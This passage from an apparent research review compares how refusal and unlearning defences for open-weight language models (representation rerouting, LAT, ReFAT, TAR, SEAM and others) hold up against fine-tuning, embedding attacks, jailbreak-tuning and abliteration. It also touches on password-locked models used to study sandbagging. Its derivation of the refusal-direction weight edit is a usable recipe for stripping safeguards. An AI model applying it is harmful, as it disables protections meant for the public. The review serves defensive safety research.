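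For an attacker, filtered models and models treated with RR differ mostly in the data needed to attack them. Teaching a filtered model requires good training texts, while fine-tuning on an encyclopaedia is enough to recover the suppressed knowledge in a model treated with RR. Good training texts are harder to get than computing power. According to Li and colleagues, the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms, since someone who can run 100 steps can usually run thousands more. Each of their attacks took about 17 hours on two data-centre GPUs.

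The experiment is limited by its models, which knew so little of the biology being tested that filtering removed little for an attack to bring back. The unfiltered model answered only 43.2% of the 868 questions correctly and the more strictly filtered one 34.7%, a difference of less than nine percentage points. To check whether the filtered models were simply worse at the multiple-choice format, O'Brien and colleagues trained a filtered and an unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 documents of multiple-choice questions. Both improved by about two points, so the gap remained. Still, a more capable filtered model might learn the missing biology from fewer papers, and its resistance might not last as long.

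### Filtering and RR together

A model trained on filtered data can still use the filtered-out facts if they appear in the prompt, for example because a search tool has fetched a paper. Adding RR can prevent this. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions with the help of a language model, each based on the abstract of a biology paper, and tested models with and without the abstract in the prompt. When given the abstract, the filtered models did well, but models that combined filtering with RR did not.

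If RR had only deleted facts, the model could still have copied the answer from the abstract. The model's failure to do so suggests that RR disrupts the processing of any text on the subject, whether the information comes from the weights or the prompt. This disruption helps against an attacker who can only write prompts. It also fits the quick recovery under fine-tuning, because an attacker has to undo one general disruption rather than restore thousands of separate facts.

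Combining RR with filtering also worked better than filtering alone when the prompt contained 16 worked examples, and when an attacker perturbed the activations. Nearly all the resistance to fine-tuning came from filtering, and O'Brien and colleagues say only that adding RR "might offer slight improvements" there.

None of O'Brien and colleagues' defences survived an attack that first fine-tuned the model and then put the relevant paper in the prompt. Fine-tuning overcomes one defence by letting the model process the subject normally again, and the paper overcomes the other by supplying the facts that filtering had kept out. The researchers point out that such an attacker may gain little from the model, since anyone able to find the right paper could also read it. The gain depends on how much expertise the paper requires and how well the model explains it, and a multiple-choice test doesn't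 measure either.

Besides withholding biology knowledge, the researchers trained models on deliberately falsified biology. This training slowed relearning slightly on the multiple-choice test but often raised the filtered models' scores on the other tests. The researchers suspect that training on any biology text, even false text, made the models better at guessing.

### When the target is behaviour

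Filtering worked because dangerous biology requires particular facts, which appear in a small part of a model's training data. Complying with harmful requests or using toxic language requires no such facts. O'Brien and colleagues expected filtering to do little against such behaviour. They tested this on two 1.7-billion-parameter models from Maini and colleagues, one of which was trained on data without toxic and harmful text.

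They treated both models with RR alone and with RR plus LAT, then attacked them in five ways: worked examples in the prompt, a universal version of the GCG token search, perturbed activations, full fine-tuning and LoRA. The fine-tuning attacks used 3,900 harmful examples for five epochs, or 1,218 steps, a far more demanding test of refusals than the 16 steps Che and colleagues used on chat models.

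As expected, the filtered model was only slightly harder to fine-tune than the unfiltered one, and it was much easier to break with worked examples. But O'Brien and colleagues write that RR and RR with LAT "were effective". If this includes 1,218 steps of harmful fine-tuning, it's the best result for RR on refusals in this literature, and it conflicts with tests in which a few dozen or a few hundred examples broke RR models.

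There are reasons to doubt that this result shows carryover. The verdict covers all five attacks together, and three of them don't change the weights. The untreated models were already fairly resistant to two of the five, the GCG search and the perturbed activations, which makes a good average easier to reach. O'Brien and colleagues also changed the StrongREJECT instructions so that the grader rated how correct an answer was, so a model that tried to comply but got everything wrong would score low. A model this small may often do that, especially after training that scrambles its activations on harmful text. To count the result as carryover, one would want separate scores for the two fine-tuning attacks and the share of answers that were refusals.

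Mohammadi Sepahvand, Triantafillou and colleagues (2026) judge similar behaviour less favourably in *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization*, which uses RR as one of several comparisons. They trained two versions of GPT-2 and the 2-billion-parameter Gemma to stop producing toxic text, then fine-tuned them on either 10 toxic examples or 1,000 harmless ones. The harmless set serves the same purpose as the Wikipedia articles above, since it contains little from which a model could relearn toxicity.

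They conclude that the existing methods they compared, including RR, fail against relearning, and that their own method holds up better. Their method trains the model until a small classifier can't tell its activations on toxic text from those on harmless text. This is weak evidence about RR in a current chat model, because they were promoting a rival defence, had to adapt RR to a task it wasn't designed for, and used GPT-2, which dates from 2019.

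### A locked capability that fine-tuning barely recovered

RR reportedly did hold up against fine-tuning in one experiment, which used password-locked models. Researchers train such a model to answer questions correctly only when the prompt contains a password, and otherwise to give wrong answers even though it has learned the right ones. These models serve as test cases for sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly in an evaluation.

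In *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026) locked eleven models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters and looked for ways to get the right answers without the password. Most of the questions were about grade-school science. Fine-tuning the locked models recovered between 90% and 103% of the lost accuracy. So did grafting, the researchers' own method. It finds the direction in which activations differ with and without the password, then sets each activation's position along that direction to its value with the password.

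They then added RR to a locked model, training it to reroute the activations that occur without the password. Across four seeds, grafting now recovered −11%, meaning it made the answers slightly worse. Fine-tuning recovered at most 19%.

The capability was still intact, since the model came within 0.04 of its original accuracy when given the password. Removing the RR adapter restored the ordinary password lock, which fine-tuning easily breaks. An attacker who has a copy of the model from before RR, or who can separate the adapter from the rest of the weights, can therefore bypass RR without any training. The experiment showed only that gradient descent starting from the hardened weights didn't recover the capability.

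It is unclear how strong this fine-tuning attack was. The main text doesn't give the number of steps or report a search over learning rates, and the 19% is an upper limit that the researchers report for fine-tuning and two other interventions together. Settings that unlock an ordinary locked model may work poorly on one with RR. The RR chat model didn't withstand the wider search by Hossain and colleagues, and RR failed to protect biology knowledge from 50 steps of fine-tuning in experiments by Che and colleagues. Until someone repeats the attack on the locked model with more steps and several learning rates, the 19% is best read as resistance to one attack of unknown strength.

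Le and colleagues argue that grafting fails because RR changes the activations anew each time the model processes a prompt, so later layers can undo a correction made in an earlier one. They fitted a linear map that moved the locked activations almost exactly to where they should have been, with an error of 0.01 along the direction that mattered, but it recovered nothing. Their explanation covers edits that leave the weights unchanged, but not the fine-tuning result, because fine-tuning can change the later layers too.

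The model was a reconstruction of one from *The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of methods for bringing out hidden capabilities. Some of the benchmark's models were password-locked and had RR added to make them harder to unlock. According to Le and colleagues' summary, fine-tuning brought out the hidden capabilities but steering the activations did not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. If this also holds for the models with RR, it is evidence against the idea that RR generally makes a locked capability resistant to fine-tuning.

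Le and colleagues also ran grafting on the model with RR that Hofstätter and colleagues released, and the result depended almost entirely on how they scored it. When they compared the probabilities of the answer letters, grafting seemed to recover 89% of the lost accuracy. When they let the model write freely, much of its text was incoherent, with a coherence rating of 0.45, compared with about 1.0 when it had the password. Counting only coherent answers, grafting recovered 35% of the lost accuracy over three seeds.

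The same doubt applies to every multiple-choice result in this area, including RR's 0.66 on WMDP-Bio, because a model that picks the right letter may still be unable to write a usable explanation. Fine-tuning on biology papers probably also restores fluent writing on the subject, since it trains the model to produce that kind of text, but confirming this would require grading written answers.

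## Removing refusals by editing weights or activations directly

Fine-tuning attackers need training examples, but other attackers compute a change to the model directly, using only lists of requests without answers. Such an edit can't teach a model biology or chemistry, because it contains no information about either. If the edited model gives a competent harmful answer, it must already have been able to write that answer. Direct edits are therefore a clearer test than fine-tuning of whether hardening removed a capability or only blocked it.

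### The refusal direction

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, ran chat models on 128 harmful and 128 harmless instructions and recorded the activations. They subtracted the harmless average from the harmful one, as ReFAT also does, and scaled the resulting vector v to length 1:

r = v / ‖v‖

They did this at every layer and at each token position between the instruction and the answer, then kept the direction that best controlled refusals on separate instructions. To remove it from an activation h, they subtracted the part of h that lies along r:

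h′ = h − (h·r) r

Since r·r = 1, the new activation has h′·r = h·r − h·r = 0, so later layers receive no signal along r.

In the toy example used earlier, a harmful request has the activation (2, 1), and the weights w = (2, 0) give it a refusal score of 4. Suppose a harmless request has the activation (0, 1), which scores 0, so the model answers it. The difference between the two activations is (2, 0), so r = (1, 0), and removing r turns (2, 1) into (0, 1). The harmful request now has the same activation as the harmless one, so the model answers it too. Doubling w doesn't help, because (0, 1) still scores 0. A larger margin means a fine-tuning attacker needs an extra step, but it doesn't stop someone who removes the direction. The removal also shifts the activation by 2, more than the shift of 1 that the toy model could withstand.

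Removing r makes the averages for harmful and harmless requests coincide. But real requests differ in thousands of dimensions, so individual harmful requests may still differ from harmless ones in other ways, and a model could learn to use those differences to refuse.

An attacker can write the same removal into the weights. The residual stream is a sum of the token's embedding e and the outputs of the components so far:

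h = e + W₁a₁ + W₂a₂ + …

Here aⱼ is the internal activation of component j and Wⱼ is its output matrix. Removing r is a linear operation, P = I − rrᵀ, so removing it from the sum is the same as removing it from every term:

Ph = Pe + PW₁a₁ + PW₂a₂ + …

Replacing each W with PW, and each embedding e with Pe, gives a model that never writes anything along r, so it behaves exactly like the original model with r removed from its activations at inference. The change to each matrix, −rrᵀW, has rank one. This edit is the basis of abliteration, which has been used to make thousands of uncensored models on Hugging Face.

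Arditi and colleagues tested the removal on 13 open models with up to 72 billion parameters, and it sharply reduced refusals in all of them. Adding v to the activations made models refuse harmless requests. On HarmBench, the edited Llama 2 models complied with 61% to 80% of harmful requests, but with 4% to 23% when the researchers included Llama 2's default system prompt, which contains safety guidelines. An attacker with the weights can leave that prompt out. Editing a model with 70 billion parameters cost less than $5 in computation. In the largest model of each family, accuracy on MMLU fell by at most 1.4 points.

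Attackers can also prune a model, which means deleting some of its weights or neurons. Arditi and colleagues cite work by Wei and colleagues, who weakened models' safety this way while keeping them useful. There is little evidence on how pruning affects hardened models. Che and colleagues included one pruning attack in their tests of nine versions of Llama 3 and found it less effective than fine-tuning.

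### How latent adversarial training changes the direction

In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025) found that LAT concentrates refusal in fewer directions, which makes each of them more important. They had expected LAT to spread refusal out, because it disturbs activations during training.

They compared three versions of Llama-2-7B-chat: the original with its ordinary safety training, one with added adversarial training on embeddings, and one with added LAT at the fourth layer. They computed the difference in activations within each of 100 pairs of harmful and harmless instructions. They then used singular value decomposition, which finds the direction that accounts for the most variation in these differences, then the next best direction at right angles to it, and so on.

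| Version | First direction | Second direction |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 49% | 5% |
| Embedding adversarial training | 44% | 5% |
| LAT | 54% | 20% |

LAT concentrated about three quarters of the variation in two directions. A more concentrated signal is easier to estimate from a sample of prompts, which could help an attacker. To test this, Abbas and colleagues computed a refusal direction from layer 14 of each model, removed it at all layers, and counted how many of 520 harmful requests the model refused. They also tested removing a direction computed from one model from a different model.

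| Attacked model | Own direction removed | Ordinary model's direction removed | LAT model's direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary safety training | 20.4% refused | 20.4% refused | 10.8% refused |
| Embedding adversarial training | 38.1% refused | 24.0% refused | 13.7% refused |
| LAT | 16.9% refused | 25.8% refused | 16.9% refused |

The first column of results counts against LAT. It tests each model with a direction computed from that same model, which is what someone who downloads a model would normally use, and the LAT version refused least. It refused much less than the version given embedding adversarial training, but only 3.5 points less than the version given ordinary safety training. Abbas and colleagues describe this second gap as notable, but it is only about 1.4 times the standard error of the difference. It is safer to conclude that LAT gave no benefit against a direction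 computed from the LAT model itself.

In the other columns, the LAT model refused the most requests whenever all three models faced the same direction. The LAT model's own direction reduced refusals the most in every model, so an attacker who had all three models could use it against any of them. The LAT model would then refuse 16.9% of requests, the embedding-trained model 13.7% and the ordinary model 10.8%. This ranks LAT first instead of last, although its lead over the embedding-trained model could be due to chance. The order makes little practical difference, since each model stopped refusing more than four fifths of the requests.

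Yu and colleagues also found that embedding training (CAT) withstood refusal removal better than LAT on Llama 3, but both methods did better than the undefended model. They tested a published LAT model trained against targeted attacks at several layers, while Abbas and colleagues used the untargeted form at one layer, so the two studies don't contradict each other. Neither study suggests that LAT offers much protection against refusal removal.

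### Training against the removal

ReFAT trains a model to refuse even when its refusal direction is missing, so it should withstand attacks that remove that direction better than any others. It cut the attack's success rate on Llama 3 from 53.3% to 10.4%. Yu and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern in two other models.

| Added training | Mistral-7B, direction removed | Gemma-7B, direction removed |
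|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 92.8% |
| Refusal training without an adversary | 70.0% | 44.2% |
| R2D2 | 44.6% | not tested |
| CAT | 67.2% | 64.4% |
| ReFAT | 21.1% | 18.8% |

Without any attack, the ReFAT versions of Mistral and Gemma gave harmful answers to 5.8% and 5.2% of the requests, so removing the direction still more than tripled the rate. On Llama 3, the rate rose only from 7.6% to 10.4%. Sample responses from the Llama model often began in the cheerful tone of an attacked model but then declined anyway. The model had evidently learned to recognise harm from something other than that direction.

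Resistance to prompt attacks also does not reliably carry over to attacks that remove the refusal direction. On Gemma, CAT resisted prompt attacks far better than plain refusal training did, but it did worse when the attacker removed the refusal direction.

The tests of ReFAT used almost the same operation as its training, but an attacker may compute the direction from different prompts or remove several directions at once. *Minionese* (2026), a study of multilingual safety, reports that Wollschläger and colleagues found that whole families of directions can control refusal, and that Zhao and colleagues separated a direction for recognising harm from one for refusing. *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?* (2026) warns that defences built around estimating one direction may lose their value against attacks that work differently.

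*An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks* (2025) describes a simpler defence, which trains models on extended refusals that spread the refusal signal over more tokens. In the paper's tests, abliteration lowered the refusal rates of ordinary models by 70 to 80 percentage points, while models trained on extended refusals still refused more than 90% of harmful requests. Abliteration damaged the general abilities of the defended models more than those of the ordinary ones, and none of the defended models stayed fully coherent. This may be an advantage for a developer, since the attacker ends up with a worse model.

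Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, go after the estimate itself. Their defence makes harmful and harmless requests harder to tell apart along r. It reduces

d = (m₁ − m₂)² / (s₁² + s₂²)

where m₁ and m₂ are the average positions of the harmful and harmless activations along r, and s₁² and s₂² are their variances. If the averages are 5 apart and both variances are 1, then d is 12.5. If training brings the averages to within 1 of each other, d falls to 0.5, and the two groups overlap so much that r says little about which requests are harmful. Other terms in the loss keep the model refusing, so it has to rely on features that the attacker's calculation misses.

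Brugere and colleagues compared INSEP, their own method, with six other defences, including RR, LAT and ReFAT, on eight models. They report that INSEP had the best average on a score that combines safety with coherence and general ability. The combined score is sensible because a harm classifier classifies gibberish as safe, although the researchers were evaluating their own method.

That problem is especially relevant to RR, which scrambles harmful answers as the model writes them. Removing the refusal direction may make an RR model start to comply while its answers remain incoherent. According to Brugere and colleagues, removing a single direction leaves RR intact, but a later attack by Piras and colleagues that removes several directions breaks it.

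### Embedding attacks on representation rerouting

RR has a similar record against attacks that perturb the prompt's embeddings, as the adversary in CAT does. In Zou and colleagues' original evaluation, these attacks succeeded on 15.7% of requests to the Mistral model with RR and 9.6% of requests to the Llama 3 model with RR. These low rates were part of the argument that RR removes a model's ability to produce harmful output.

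Schwinn and Geisler (2024), in *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, attacked the same two models with the same code and evaluation script. They found that the original attack was very sensitive to its learning rate, so they changed the optimiser and the starting point of the search. The attack's success rate rose to 57.2% on Mistral and 51.7% on Llama 3. They then generated several responses per attack instead of one, and the rate reached 100% on both models.

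The last change makes it easier for an attack to count as successful, since one harmful response among several is enough. That is fair for this threat, because an attacker running the model can read all the responses and keep the best. Even without that change, the attack succeeded more than three times as often as in the original evaluation on Mistral and more than five times as often on Llama 3. The RR models had looked robust largely because the first attack was poorly tuned. Poor tuning may also explain why embedding attacks did little damage in the tests by Hossain and colleagues, who tried only one configuration.

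An embedding attack falls between a jailbreak and a change to the weights. Like a jailbreak, it acts through the input and leaves the weights θ unchanged, so its success again shows that those weights could produce the harmful answer. But the attacker needs gradients from inside the model and must feed it vectors that correspond to no text, which a hosted chat service doesn't allow. As with LoRA, the attacker in effect trains a small set of new numbers to use alongside the fixed weights, but these numbers enter with the prompt instead of in the layers.

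Zou and colleagues called the embedding attack unrealistically strong in their original paper. Schwinn and Geisler agree for proprietary models, but consider it relevant to open-weight ones. They also point out that RR is not the only defence with this weakness. Their result doesn't show that RR fails against text prompts, but it does undercut the claim that RR made the models intrinsically safer, because that claim was about what the models could produce, whatever attack was used.

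Zou and colleagues also reported that RR cut the success rate of an attack on the activations from 91.2% to 8.7% on Llama 3 and from 73.7% to 6.2% on Mistral. Schwinn and Geisler did not revisit that attack. Since better tuning made the embedding attack more successful, these figures are best read as the success rates of one attack, not as an upper limit for such attacks.

### Defences that survive fine-tuning better than direct edits

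A model that resisted harmful fine-tuning could still be vulnerable to a direct edit. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this mainly on TAR and SEAM, two defences designed against fine-tuning. SEAM arranges the weights so that gradient steps towards harmful answers also ruin the model's general ability. Abliteration is a direct edit that takes no gradient steps, so it never triggers that damage.

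For Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the researchers computed a direction at each of the 32 layers and edited one layer at a time at three strengths, producing 96 edited models. They counted a request as broken if any of the 96 models answered it harmfully. They also tested a single edit that they had chosen in advance using separate requests.

| Benchmark | Defence | No attack | One edit | Any of 96 edits |
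|---|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | SEAM | 2% | 58% | 73% |
| BeaverTails | TAR | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| AdvBench | SEAM | 0% | 84% | 96% |
| AdvBench | TAR | 4% | 30% | 68% |
| HarmBench | SEAM | 1% | 8% | 93% |
| HarmBench | TAR | 29% | 40% | 77% |

SEAM gave little protection. On HarmBench, one edit barely changed the attack success rate, but five edits chosen the same way raised it to 90%. Attackers can also combine methods. On a 3-billion-parameter SEAM model, abliteration alone succeeded on 41% of BeaverTails requests, prefilling alone on 20%, and the two together on 80%.

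The evidence about TAR is less consistent. Elsewhere in the paper, the success rates for the same full search are 62% on AdvBench and 33% on HarmBench. The 33% can't be right if the other figures are, because five edits picked at random already reached 52%. TAR withstood a single edit well on BeaverTails, but its accuracy on MMLU was 47.4%, compared with 68.0% for the undefended model, so some of its apparent safety may come from reduced capability. The last column also makes the attack look more effective than it is, because 96 attempts give the model many more chances to comply, and the judge more chances to err, than the single attempt in the "no attack" column.

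A second experiment compared both kinds of attack and added three more fine-tuning defences, RepNoise, Vaccine and Booster. The fine-tuning data contained 1,000 examples, a tenth of them harmful. All five defences reduced the success rate of fine-tuning, and TAR reduced it the most, from 76.6% to 50.4%. Abliteration succeeded 83.0% of the time against TAR and 99.0% against the undefended model. The 83.0% figure is much higher than the 26% in the first experiment, which used a different judge, so TAR's absolute level of resistance is uncertain. The comparison does show that a defended model can resist a good share of fine-tuning attacks and still lose most of its refusals to an edit that involves no training. The experiment did not test RR, LAT or ReFAT.

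Kuo and colleagues then built abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), which removes the refusal direction during training and makes harmful answers less likely in the edited model. ART lowered the success rate of abliteration from 99.0% to 65.0% but left that of fine-tuning almost unchanged at 76.8%. Combining ART with TAR brought the rates to 67.0% for abliteration and 43.0% for fine-tuning. On a small Gemma model, ART also raised refusals of harmless requests from 0% to 11%.

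Kuo and colleagues suspect that a model refuses more reliably when it keeps harmful and harmless requests clearly apart. After abliteration, the two groups were most distinct in the TAR model, less so in the SEAM model and least in the undefended one, the same order as their resistance to abliteration. INSEP pushes the groups together, but this is compatible with that explanation because it reduces the separation only along the direction that the attacker will remove, while Kuo and colleagues looked at what remained after the removal. A model that resists this edit needs to distinguish harmful requests in ways that an average doesn't capture. Such a model might still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, which Brugere and colleagues treat as a separate threat and did not test.

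## Whether resistance to prompts predicts resistance to fine-tuning

Developers often test safety only on the original model, so an evaluator judging its resistance to tampering may have only a jailbreak score. Attackers with access to the weights have broken every hardened chat model in the main tests, but the score could still be useful if models that resist prompts better also take more effort to break by fine-tuning. Checking this requires many models that have all faced the same attacks.

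### Sixty-five unlearned models

Che and colleagues built such a collection of 65 models from their unlearning experiments by saving eight checkpoints from each of eight unlearning methods and adding a published TAR model. They ran the same kinds of attack on each model as on the chat models, five through the prompt and six through tampering, and recorded how much each attack raised the WMDP-Bio score. Of these attacks, LoRA and full fine-tuning on biology papers are the closest to harmful fine-tuning, although some runs used non-hazardous papers.

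Across models, the success rates of the prompt attacks were strongly correlated with one another, with correlations of 0.78 to 0.97. The tampering attacks generally had weaker and more varied correlations, both with prompt attacks and among themselves. A model that resisted one kind of prompt attack would therefore probably resist another, but an evaluator could infer much less about whether it would resist LoRA fine-tuning.

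Pruning and benign fine-tuning were exceptions, because when the researchers grouped the attacks by similarity, these two were grouped with the prompt attacks that use no gradients. Harmful fine-tuning was separate, and its LoRA and full versions were less similar to each other than prompt attacks were to activation attacks. One plausible reason is that pruning and benign fine-tuning disturb a model without targeting the suppressed knowledge, so they mostly test how fragile the suppression is, while harmful fine-tuning targets the knowledge directly. The CRL chat model fits this pattern, since it resisted prompts and benign fine-tuning better than the undefended model but did no better against malicious attacks.

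Che and colleagues also looked for a simpler description of the results. Write Aᵢ for the eleven score increases of model i, Ā for the average over all models and sᵢ for the model's unlearning score. They centred and weighted each row,

Aᵢ → √sᵢ · (Aᵢ − Ā)

so that models with better unlearning counted for more. They then applied principal component analysis, which ranks directions by how much of the variation between models they account for. Three components explained 89% of the variation. The first largely separated the two harmful fine-tuning attacks from the rest.

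The researchers infer that different attacks exploit related mechanisms, but the choice of attacks partly explains the result. Five of the eleven were prompt attacks, and the lowest correlation between any two of these was 0.78. If all five varied equally and every pair had that correlation, one component would explain (1 + 4 × 0.78) / 5 = 82% of their variation. A few components would therefore have explained much of the variation across all eleven attacks even if tampering worked quite differently from prompting.

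### An inference that works better in one direction

Roughly speaking, harmful fine-tuning is almost always stronger than prompting, although the success of the two attacks is weakly correlated across models. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best of the five prompt attacks on 64 of the 65 models.

If a model's highest score under prompt attacks almost never exceeds its highest score under harmful fine-tuning, then a low fine-tuning score is evidence that the model will also resist prompts. Resisting prompts is only weak evidence that a model will resist fine-tuning, because a low prompt score doesn't limit how high the fine-tuning score can be. For example, the unlearned RR model resisted prompts well but did not resist tampering, while TAR largely resisted both.

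There is a reason to expect resistance to prompts to predict resistance to fine-tuning. A fine-tuner can train a model to treat a plain request as it already treats a jailbroken one, so enough fine-tuning should bring out any behaviour that a prompt can. Prompts can't bring out everything that fine-tuning can, because some changes to the weights produce behaviour that no input would draw from the original model. But the argument assumes enough fine-tuning, and a short attack may not provide it.

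A harder test used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Only the researchers affiliated with the institute knew how the attack worked. Fine-tuning matched or beat it on 60 of the 65 models, so the bound failed on five. Results from pruning and benign fine-tuning still correlated with the attack's success, though more weakly than with the success of the published attacks.

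These counts are also weaker evidence than they seem, because checkpoints from one training run resemble each other. Che and colleagues warn that their data points are not independent and report p-values only as a guide to the geometry. If each unlearning method counts as a single observation, even eight successes out of eight would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 31% on new methods, at 95% confidence. Their rule that a prompt must work on every question probably also lowered P.

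A defence designed against fine-tuning could in principle leave a model vulnerable to prompts. When Kuo and colleagues tried prefilling on a small Qwen model with the SEAM defence, the attack success rate rose from 1% to 34%. But SEAM hardly resists fine-tuning either. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it lowered the success rate of a fine-tuning attack only from 76.6% to 73.4%, so it isn't a clear example of a defence that stops fine-tuning but not prompts. TAR resisted that attack best and also did well against prefilling, which raised the success rate from 1% to 2% on the small Qwen model and from 5% to 9% on the Llama model. An evaluator should therefore rely on results measured after fine-tuning, not on whether a developer trained the model to resist it.

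### Predicting the worst prompt attack

An evaluator who has already run several prompt attacks might still learn something from tampering attacks. Che and colleagues used linear regressions to predict a model's score increase under the most successful prompt attack from its results under a few other attacks. They tested each regression on an unlearning method that was left out when fitting it. With four attacks as predictors, accuracy rose from 0.77 to 0.83, where 1 is perfect, when tampering attacks could be among the four. The five best sets of three predictors each included at least one tampering attack. Tampering attacks did not consistently improve predictions for the average prompt attack.

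The gain is modest, and selection may account for some of it, because the researchers reported the best set of predictors in each case. With one of six prompt attacks held out, there are only 5 ways to choose four predictors from the remaining five, but adding the six tampering attacks raises that to 330. The best of 330 sets will tend to look better than the best of 5 even if tampering carries no extra information. On the other hand, the two strongest prompt attacks, GCG and AutoPrompt, are closely related, with a correlation of 0.88. This made prompt attacks unusually easy to predict from each other, and a new attack might resemble them less.

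Changing the test weakened the predictions further. The models' scores on the AI Security Institute's own test of dual-use biology had a correlation of 0.64 with their WMDP-Bio scores. Results from pruning and benign fine-tuning explained some of the differences that WMDP-Bio left unexplained, but results from the other attacks explained almost none. An attack that reveals hidden answers to one set of biology questions may reveal little about another set, let alone about fraud or cybercrime.

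### Nine chat models

There is much less evidence on refusals. Che and colleagues repeated the analysis on their nine versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct and found no clear correlation between the success of tampering attacks and that of prompt attacks. But with nine models, a correlation has to exceed about 0.67 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, so a moderate one could easily go unnoticed. Three components explained 96% of the variation, but nine centred data points can have at most eight components, however many attacks one runs.

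Harmful fine-tuning matched or beat the five prompt attacks on every model except the uncensored one, but it did not generally beat Cascade, the multi-turn attack. Success under the single-turn tampering attacks correlated with success under Cascade, though again across only nine models. So for chat models, 16 steps of fine-tuning don't give a safe upper limit on what a strong prompt attack can achieve. A longer fine-tuning attack with a search over settings, like the one Hossain and colleagues used, would probably give a better limit, but they did not compare it with Cascade.

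### Jailbreaks inside the training data

Murphy and colleagues found a different link between prompts and weights. In jailbreak-tuning, the attacker adds the same jailbreak to every harmful training example, then uses it again when making requests of the fine-tuned model. The researchers compared four kinds of addition:

- competing-objectives jailbreaks, which play the model's helpfulness off against its safety training
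- mismatched-generalisation jailbreaks, which ask for answers in a cipher or a language with little safety training
- backdoors, which are unrelated trigger phrases
- style instructions, such as a request for a formal tone.

The last two kinds don't work as jailbreaks on their own. In the main experiments, the researchers fine-tuned models for three epochs on 100 harmful examples mixed with enough benign data that about 2% of the set was harmful. They fine-tuned versions of OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 and Google's Gemini through those companies' services, and Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku through Amazon's cloud service. They ran further tests on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B. They used StrongREJECT to score responses to 60 harmful requests.

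Competing-objectives jailbreaks produced scores near the maximum on every model in the main comparison. Fine-tuning GPT-4o on plain harmful examples gave a score of about 0.35, and adding a style instruction raised it to 0.7 or more. Several well-known jailbreaks used only as prompts scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, though the researchers tried each just once per request. Three of the four OpenAI models they checked kept roughly their original MMLU scores after jailbreak-tuning.

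For each model, the researchers plotted how well each jailbreak worked as a prompt against how well it worked in jailbreak-tuning. The relation was consistently positive, even when they left out the jailbreaks that scored zero as prompts. They give no correlation coefficient in the text, and they caution that they had few data points, especially for jailbreaks that worked well without fine-tuning.

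Their results for GPT-4 are less straightforward. Only 0.5% of the training examples in this experiment were harmful, so fine-tuning on plain harmful examples did little damage. The table gives the results after three epochs.

| Addition to the harmful examples | Refusals | StrongREJECT score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.8% | 0.03 |
| Backdoor phrase | 67.9% | 0.22 |
| Cipher | 52.9% | 0.20 |
| Competing-objectives jailbreak | 52.1% | 0.36 |
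| Harmless instruction about context and style | 39.2% | 0.46 |

The harmless instruction did more damage than the real jailbreak, and this was still true after four and five epochs. How well a prompt works as a jailbreak therefore can't be the only thing that determines its effect in fine-tuning. A distinctive addition to the prompt may make the attack more effective because the model can learn to comply when the addition appears without changing how it answers other requests. Consistent with this, jailbreak-tuned GPT-4 models remained much safer on requests without the jailbreak, so an evaluator who tried only plain requests could miss the damage. Murphy and colleagues say they don't fully understand why either jailbreaks or backdoors have such a large effect.

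### Does the link favour hardening?

Murphy and colleagues suggest that developers could use prompt tests, which take little compute, to find the most dangerous jailbreaks, then train against those to make the model less vulnerable to fine-tuning that uses them. If jailbreaks that work better as prompts also work better in fine-tuning, then making them less effective as prompts might also make them less effective in fine-tuning.

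The correlation doesn't establish that resistance to prompts predicts resistance to fine-tuning. It compares different jailbreaks on the same model, whereas the case for hardening depends on how the same jailbreak performs on different models. Even if the relation were causal, it would give little reason to expect hardening to protect a model. Hardening can at most reduce a jailbreak's strength as a prompt to zero, and backdoors and style instructions already have almost none. They still produced severe attacks when used in fine-tuning, some of which scored 0.7 or more on GPT-4o.

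The experiments on Llama and Qwen suggest that a good jailbreak mainly makes fine-tuning work sooner. The researchers varied the number of harmful examples from 10 to 100 in a set of 5,000, along with the learning rate and the number of epochs. All the attacks did little with very weak training and reached about the same high level with strong training. Competing-objectives jailbreaks had a clear lead only at intermediate strengths. When Hossain and colleagues trained on harmful examples alone, the advantage nearly vanished. Competing-objectives jailbreak-tuning scored 0.84 on average, compared with 0.82 for ordinary full fine-tuning.

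If a jailbreak already works some of the time, an attacker may need less fine-tuning, because the model is closer to complying when training begins. Hardening the model against jailbreaks would remove this advantage and so delay the attack. A delay could matter to a provider that limits how many harmful examples get into a customer's training data. It would matter much less for an open-weight model, because an attacker can add more examples or train for longer.

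Nobody appears to have tested this directly. Murphy and colleagues studied models as companies deploy them and did not examine defences against tampering. TamperBench comes closest, since it applies jailbreak-tuning to several hardened models. But its attackers had far more harmful data than a provider's filter would let through, and the published results don't relate a jailbreak's strength as a prompt to its effect in fine-tuning. A direct test would measure how well a range of jailbreaks works as prompts on a hardened model and on the original version, then jailbreak-tune both with increasing numbers of harmful examples. If hardening helps, the jailbreaks it weakened most as prompts should also need the most additional harmful examples to work in fine-tuning.

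## Defences trained against the fine-tuning attacker

Several defences are trained against a simulated attacker who changes the model's weights. Judging prompt hardening fairly requires knowing how well these defences work. If they withstand fine-tuning well, RR and LAT probably failed because they were trained against the wrong adversary. If they also fail, the problem is harder than choosing the right adversary.

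### How TAR simulates an attack

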